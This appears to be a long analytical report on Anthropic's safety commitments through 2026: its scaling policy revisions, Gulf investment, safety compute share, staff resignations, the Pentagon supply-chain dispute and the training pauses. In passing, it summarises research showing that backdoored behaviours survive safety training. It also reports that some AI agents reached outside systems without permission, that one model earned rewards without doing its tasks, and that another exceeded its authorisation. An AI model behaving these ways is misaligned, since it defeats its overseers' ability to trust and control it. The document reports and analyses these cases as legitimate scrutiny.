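*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, provides some evidence for this. They trained hidden behaviours into models and found that these survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models they tested. A laboratory with only small models would have got a more reassuring result. But the finding supports having access to large models more clearly than it supports selling them or having the best ones. In May 2026 Anthropic extended the argument to research on how AI affects security, the economy and society, which it says also requires close contact with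 frontier systems (Anthropic 2026).

The argument is too permissive because it can justify almost any commercial step. Safety research needs frontier models, which need money from customers and investors, so nearly anything that pleases customers or investors counts as a contribution to safety. Selling coding tools, releasing a model a month early and taking money from a government the founders dislike all pay for research. A company that only wanted to get rich could make the same argument and take the same steps. Vox wrote that one could find the reasoning "more than a little self-serving", and reported that a leaked pitch deck sought up to $5 billion for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

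Daniela Amodei answered that investors who cared only about returns might have picked the wrong company. Anthropic also pointed to its legal form and to a planned trust that would eventually elect most of its directors. These arrangements affect who makes the decisions but don't establish what those people would refuse to do, so Anthropic also had to state those limits in advance.

### Claude in 2022, and a disputed promise

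Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it. It had not yet published any rule that required it to hold a model back. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had put safety research ahead of deployment, and had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. Amodei has also said that he did not want to set off a race. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 set one off and made OpenAI a household name. Anthropic opened Claude to approved users in March 2023 and offered Claude 2 to the general public in July.

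In hindsight, Anthropic lost a great deal by waiting. The decision is weaker evidence of what the founders were prepared to lose, because hardly anyone in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly. Even so, they gave up a chance to be first and had no obvious commercial reason to wait.

It is harder to establish what Anthropic promised about advancing the frontier. *Core Views* said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Some outsiders believed that its leaders had gone further in private and promised not to push the frontier with their releases. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, which by its own figures beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests, and critics called this a broken promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls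 raising this criticism with Anthropic's employees, many of whom disputed it.

The two sides disagree partly because "advancing the frontier" can mean publishing a method that every rival can copy, or releasing a better model than any on sale. The *Core Views* statement covered only the first. Anthropic encouraged the broader reading in 2022, when it held Claude back until others had caught up. The published record does not prove that Anthropic broke a promise, though the company let a flattering impression stand, much as OpenAI had done with the word "open".

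Anthropic's draft prospectus for its listing describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Employees told the LessWrong critic that, whatever anyone had said about the frontier, Anthropic's one explicit commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023.

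Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy consisted of if-then rules. It set capability thresholds, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone make a dangerous weapon, and tied each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Existing models needed ASL-2. A model that crossed the next threshold needed ASL-3, which meant stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what such powerful models would require.

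The rules depended on catching a dangerous model in time. Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in method, and to leave a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, it should start failing the warning tests at 100. A model that just passes at 99 units would be tested again at 396 and fail before reaching 600. If the buffer were smaller than the gap between tests, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

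PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that, if a model failed and the safeguards were not ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The rule set a point at which commercial reasons could not justify further training, which the founders' argument had not done.

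Anthropic also hoped that the policy would force its own teams to build safeguards faster, that rivals would copy it, and that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act. The first two hopes came partly true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

### The revisions before 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, after a year of using it. Its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities that confidently. It judged that these shortfalls had posed minimal risk.

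The new version kept the commitment to pause, but it extended the interval for testing improvements made after a model's main training from three months to six. It also downgraded a threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, to a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests. Anthropic's reasons were that rushing tests made them worse, and that the abilities it had first had in mind did not justify ASL-3. These reasons are plausible, but a company that misses a deadline and then extends it is doing what Barkett and colleagues warn about.

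The policy's first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It activated ASL-3 and deployed classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous questions and answers. It had built the safeguards in time, so it did not have to pause, and it has since described the cost as reasonable.

About a week before that launch, however, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. It called the revision minor. Perhaps no company could have met the stricter standard, but Anthropic relaxed it just before it was due to apply. Anthropic kept its original commitment on misuse but only a reduced one on security.

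### Version 3.0 and the pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause. The new wording is in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), whose changelog includes the 2024 wording.

| Version | What Anthropic said about pausing | Depends on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It must "temporarily pause training" if growth "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" | No |
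| 2.0, October 2024 | "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | No |
| 3.0, February 2026, if Anthropic is clearly ahead | It "will delay AI development and deployment as needed", until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" | Yes |
| 3.0, if every close rival has strong safeguards | It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good | Yes |
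| 3.0, in any other situation | No commitment to delay | Yes |

The last row covers the situation that Anthropic is most likely to face. If several developers are close together and even one is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals do not all have strong safeguards, so neither commitment applies. Both commitments concern only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, a weakness shared by the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project. A later clarification says that Anthropic, like any company, remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

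Anthropic gives several reasons. It found thresholds hard to apply because its models passed the quick biology tests, but nobody could show that they were dangerous in practice. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Governments had not acted as it had hoped. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards needed at the higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

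Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It writes that the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, mentions "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

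This argument from the less careful rival has some force in a close race. But Anthropic could have made it in September 2023, when it already had rivals and no regulator, and it promised to pause anyway. It had since learned that the promise might actually require it to pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had reported that confidently ruling out a threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". If its tests were becoming less conclusive, it had reason to be more cautious.

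Critics reply that a policy was never a commitment if it lapses when it becomes burdensome. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. The LessWrong critic says employees described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast, like Odysseus. The same discussion quotes a concession that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

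Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it can argue that nobody should have expected the text to last. That argument supports its right to revise details, but it is less convincing about the pause. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the pause as a commitment, and employees had told outsiders to hold them to it.

In the terms used here, Anthropic abandoned the commitment rather than reinterpreting it, and openly replaced it with a narrower, conditional promise. This was more honest than the alternative, which was to keep the old structure and define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. Anthropic says it could have done that, but that it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. No model had ever triggered the pause, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have honoured it. The company later paused some training in the summer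 of 2026, although no rule obliged it to.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 relies mostly on disclosure instead of the old rule. Anthropic must publish a safety roadmap, with goals it grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it defends a decision largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks, its board and the trust must both approve the report. This makes it harder to use less careful rivals as a casual justification, though the people who approve the report work within a company that has already accepted that argument.

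The disclosures have been uncomfortable enough to suggest that they are more than marketing. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged that this section of the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used its model.

The August report was worse for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for eleven months, and that Anthropic had also downgraded the safety verdict it gave itself in February. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include such filters. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so how serious the gap was depends on who the contractors were and how well Anthropic had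 checked them. On its face this was decoupling. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it, but only after the eleven months had passed.

### Money from the Gulf

Seven months before it gave up the pause, Anthropic had relaxed another restraint, its wariness of money from the Gulf states, for similar reasons. In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares on national security grounds, although the largest buyer turned out to be a company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi. Amodei also argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

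In July 2025 WIRED published extracts from a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that capital. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology, but the company was still unprofitable and needed the capital to keep up with its rivals.

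Amodei accepted that the decision would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy. He argued that taking Gulf investment was less dangerous than building huge AI data centres there, which Anthropic had opposed because whoever controls such a centre might seize the models or computing power in it. An investor with a small stake and no say in the company can do neither. He would have preferred that no American developer go to the Gulf, but others were already doing so, and he thought Anthropic could not be the only one that held back.

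The memo is a good record of a company knowingly giving way to pressure. Amodei described resource dependence in his own words, noting that investors who might fund later rounds would gain some soft power over Anthropic without having to ask for anything. His candour counts in his favour, since an insincere executive would have had little reason to list the objections. But he wrote for his staff, and the public learned of the decision from a leak.

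Anthropic broke no published promise by taking Gulf money, but it gave up an informal restraint and kept only a narrower one on data centres. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its $13 billion funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped to lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. The memo also bears out the objection to the founders' argument. Once Anthropic held that safety required it to be at the frontier, it could justify taking even the money it most disliked as serving the mission.

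### Six per cent

The share of its resources that Anthropic spends on safety was unknown until September 2026, when its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a figure for how the company divides its computing power. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For research led by AI systems, the share was about 12%.

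The 6% is a share of research computing, so it leaves out the computing that serves customers. If research took half of Anthropic's computing that week, safety work took about 3% of the total. The 6% is also a conservative estimate, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally (Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also said that computing is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on machines.

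The 6% figure still looks small for a company whose founders justified building frontier models by the needs of safety research. Anthropic could answer that the other 94% produces the models that the safety researchers study, but this repeats its founding argument and would justify 1% as easily as 6%. The trend would be more useful, but the figure covers only a single week, which the company chose. The draft prospectus describes safety work as "resource-intensive" but gives no figure for Anthropic's spending on it.

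Outsiders also can't rank Anthropic against OpenAI's pledge of 20%, because that was a share of a different total. Anthropic did report its current use of computing, whereas OpenAI had made a pledge about future use. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down, which implies that competition partly determines how it divides its computing.

### Those who left and those who stayed

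Anthropic had largely escaped the angry public resignations that OpenAI suffered, but two of its researchers left publicly in 2026.

Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February, about two weeks before version 3.0 came out. In the letter Landymore quotes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter was vaguer than some headlines, which presented it as an accusation against Anthropic. According to the longer account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he saw the same pressure in himself and in society at large, said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and hoped to study poetry. He did not name a decision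 he objected to, so the letter is poor evidence about the policy change.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the expensive first stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

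Anthropic's own policy explains the company's reasoning in nearly the same way, so Coxon was not revealing a secret. He and the company disagreed about whether that reasoning was good enough. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

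Two senior colleagues then agreed with much of what he had said, and kept their jobs. Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees are more worried.

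This differs from the pattern in the Stanford study, where long-serving staff left when a firm dropped its founders' model. Neither Sharma nor Coxon had been at Anthropic from the start, and two departures are weak evidence about the rest of a large company's staff. Those who stayed seem to accept the founders' argument but fear its consequences. They can also voice that fear, because version 3.0 bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns. OpenAI's staff had no such assurance before 2024.

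Coxon urged researchers at every laboratory to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He suggested agreements between rival developers on pace, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some kinds of progress. Anthropic's leaders also say they want coordination. If it brought every close rival up to a high standard of safety, Anthropic's own policy would again require the company to wait until it met that standard.

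## The Pentagon dispute of 2026: how developers answered the same demand

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of Defense could use its models. OpenAI, Google and xAI faced much the same demand and accepted it in some form. Companies seldom face such similar demands at nearly the same time.

### What the department wanted

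The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted on "all lawful uses", which would have made the law the only limit on how the armed forces used the model. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance* reports that the contract at stake was worth $200 million.

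In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained the two remaining limits. The first was on mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

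The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei's objection to these was mostly practical. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help the department with research to make the models reliable enough. The limit on weapons could therefore lapse as models improve, but better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

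### From a deadline to a blacklist

The dispute became public in February, when a senior official told Axios that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". The department gave the company until Friday 27 February to comply. If it refused, the department might cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to force it to remove the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

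That Friday, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March.

A day later Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, tried to ease the dispute. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the department found a replacement. He also argued that the designation was narrow, because it stopped defence contractors from using Claude as a direct part of their work for the department but not for anything else.

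The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, which defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, and that this violated its right to free speech.

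On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a technology the government relies on. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the case turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. But Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the department could reasonably fear that these would block work it considered necessary. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"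 as this kind of risk.

The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

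### What OpenAI signed

The day after its agreement, OpenAI published three "red lines" in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are almost identical to Anthropic's. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

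The contract is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and then adds conditions, most of which refer to existing law.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any lawful use except two | "All lawful purposes", with conditions |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No deliberate surveillance, including with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
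| Autonomous weapons | None until the technology is reliable and has proper oversight | None where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control |

The clause on weapons is the weakest, because the department writes the policy it refers to, and the department's current directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. OpenAI says the contract locks in current laws and policies, so later changes cannot loosen its terms. The wording it published gives a date for the weapons directive but does not explicitly exclude later changes.

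OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters on them and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract doesn't provide. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a model in a data centre could choose targets for weapons that remain connected.

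The first version of the contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring with some constraints. Three days after signing, OpenAI and the department added a sentence prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the department had given an assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

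The amendment covers the same practice Amodei had used as his example. The department may have accepted this limit from OpenAI after refusing it from Anthropic because it had no plans for such surveillance and objected mainly to a supplier imposing the limit. The new text presents the limit as the department's own understanding of the contract, which may have made it easier to accept. Or the department may think that "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave it more room than OpenAI believes. The public wording fits either explanation, and we may not find out which is right until the department and OpenAI disagree about a particular use.

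OpenAI said it amended the contract to make its principles "as clear as possible", but it was also under pressure from employees and users. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. Some users deleted ChatGPT in protest, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned in March over the agreement. The revolt was much milder than the one that brought Altman back in 2023. Most of the staff stayed, and OpenAI kept the contract.

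OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. In July, OpenAI restated its three limits in a set of national security principles, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In those principles, OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

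xAI accepted comparable terms by May. So did Google, which agreed to "any lawful purpose" on classified networks little more than a year after deleting its weapons pledge. Neither had a published promise that clearly stood in the way, so accepting the terms tested their identities less than it would have tested Anthropic's. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024 and was in much the same position. Its red lines have not yet faced a costly test, which would come if the department asked for something lawful that they forbid.

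### Whether a supplier may set limits

The Pentagon argues first that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company that adds its own prohibitions is replacing their judgment with its own, though nobody elected it. Its second argument is that commanders need to know a tool will work when they use it. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the department, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence.

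Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for managing battles and developing weapons. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he argued that this makes the company a risk, because the department's suppliers develop weapons and need software for that work. The prohibitions he listed are much broader than the two that Anthropic says it insisted on. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms of service, which the company says it had offered to relax for the department.

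Amodei accepts that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. He replies that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation, and that its two exceptions cover broad types of use, which both sides can know about in advance. He also says the department is free to choose another supplier.

That last reply seems to answer the point about authority. Anthropic's refusal to sell something does not stop the government from acting if another supplier can provide what it needs. The point about authority has more force when no other supplier can. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and by its own account the department used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. The headline of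 Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, indicates that the department still had classified work to move to other suppliers in September. For some months, then, resource dependence ran the other way, and a supplier had leverage over the government. An official could reasonably find that alarming, whatever their view of autonomous weapons.

The worry about reliability is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic like a saboteur, because a buyer can plan around a restriction the supplier has announced. The majority answers that Anthropic could change the model again later. But every software supplier can do that, which is why Anthropic says the ruling could apply to any contractor.

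### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost little on the contract itself. According to its prospectus, the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $11.6 billion came in the second quarter (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*). That leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, when it refused the Pentagon's demand. At that rate, the contract's full $200 million would have been about 1% of a year's revenue, even if the department had paid it all within a year.

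The designation threatened far more than the contract, because companies that work for the department also buy Claude. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and says customers may delay or abandon purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

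These figures come from Anthropic, which was suing over the damage. In March, when it wanted to reassure customers, the company had said that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Both statements could be true, since a cautious buyer might avoid Claude even if not legally required to. Revenue in the second quarter, the first full one after the designation, was about two and a half times that of the first, so the totals don't reveal any lost sales.

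It is unclear how much the refusal helped Anthropic commercially. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the weekend after the refusal, overtaking ChatGPT. But free users bring in little money, and IBTimes UK attributes most of the second quarter's growth to developers and businesses buying Claude Code and similar products. Those customers would probably have bought them without the refusal.

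### Why Anthropic refused

The $200 million contract alone was a small loss for Anthropic, but the department had already threatened the designation when Amodei refused, so he had to consider losing more. If Anthropic's leaders had estimated a 30% chance of a designation that would cost $2 billion in sales, the expected loss from it would have been $600 million, three times the value of the contract. They may have thought the risk was lower, since the government had never applied the label to an American company and Amodei considered the threats incoherent. If so, they expected the refusal to cost less than it did. But a low estimate of the risk would not explain why Anthropic kept refusing for the next nine months, through a defeat in court and the approach of its stock market listing.

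A second explanation is that Anthropic refused because doing so was good for its brand. The refusal surely pleased many consumers and some of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire, but the company's main customers are businesses, and the prospectus treats the dispute as a danger to its reputation with them. Anthropic also tried to play down the conflict, which would be odd if it wanted to market its defiance. Amodei's March statement said that the company had "much more in common" with the department than it had differences.

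The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg suggest another reason in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit parent can spend its share of the profits on causes such as medical research, so OpenAI's directors can present a defence contract as a way to fund good works. Anthropic's directors would find that argument harder to make, because the trust that elects most of them exists only to protect the company's mission. This is plausible, but the article doesn't report that the trust had any part in the refusal. It also gives little weight to the rule, agreed with the attorneys general, that OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of money in safety decisions. Because only one company refused, it is impossible to separate the effect of its ownership from that of its founders.

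Principle explains the refusal better than the other reasons do, because Anthropic had the usual argument for giving way and did not use it. Amodei expected another supplier to take the work, and even offered to help with the handover. Anthropic could have argued that signing would preserve some of its influence over how the military used AI, instead of leaving that to less careful rivals. Two days earlier, it had used a very similar argument to drop its commitment to pause. Its leaders may see a moral difference between failing to prevent a harm that others would cause anyway and supplying the tool themselves. A less flattering reading is that Anthropic keeps its commitments only when they don't threaten its place at the frontier, which a pause could have done but losing the Pentagon could not.

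On both readings, the two limits are commitments that Anthropic kept even though doing so hurt the company. But they were narrow. Anthropic had already agreed to give up every other restriction in its government policy before the dispute became public, and its objection to autonomous weapons will last only until the models are good enough.

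## Training pauses and a withheld model in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers reached outside systems without permission during tests and training. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their own work while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic lost customers when it refused the Pentagon, but the refusal did not slow its research. Pausing training does slow research, so it is a harder test for a developer that believes its mission depends on staying at the frontier.

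### What each company stopped

Most of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts practice tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers call these tasks and the software around them "RL environments".

The details for the summer come from the companies' own publications: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The starting date of OpenAI's wider pause comes from a weaker source, SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

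| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Work that met new security rules | By 18 August, on a smaller scale |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | 28 August, with some small experiments still on hold on 1 September |
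| OpenAI, from 20 September | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Unknown | Work on less capable models | No confirmed date by 1 December |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The report concerned only this model | No confirmed date |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Unknown, but in-house tests stopped only briefly | Other work on the models | By 31 August |
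| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Lower-risk RL training | Mostly by 31 August |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale in early September. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported on 1 December that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended.

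Anthropic's position in November was clearer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had put off pretraining from November to January and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could better detect misuse.

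Some of Anthropic's earlier pauses became public only months later. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had begun to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

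Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Anthropic later said it had paused some RL environments for several weeks after the July incidents, so it was probably holding back some training at the time. Perhaps it thought the pause was too narrow to count as slowing down.

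### What the pauses cost

Neither company has published what its pauses cost, so the best measure is lost time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei as writing that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, a two-week pause uses up about 15% of it and a six-week delay uses up nearly half.

OpenAI said that tightening its security in the summer had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The lost sales cannot be estimated because OpenAI had not announced when it would release Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the timing had been unclear even before the delay.

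The lasting overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is easier to estimate. OpenAI put it at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, so if its total computing is fixed, every 100 units of capacity now support about 83 units of monitored work. OpenAI was already short of computing. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra. Given this shortage, OpenAI might not have been able to serve every customer it lost through the delay.

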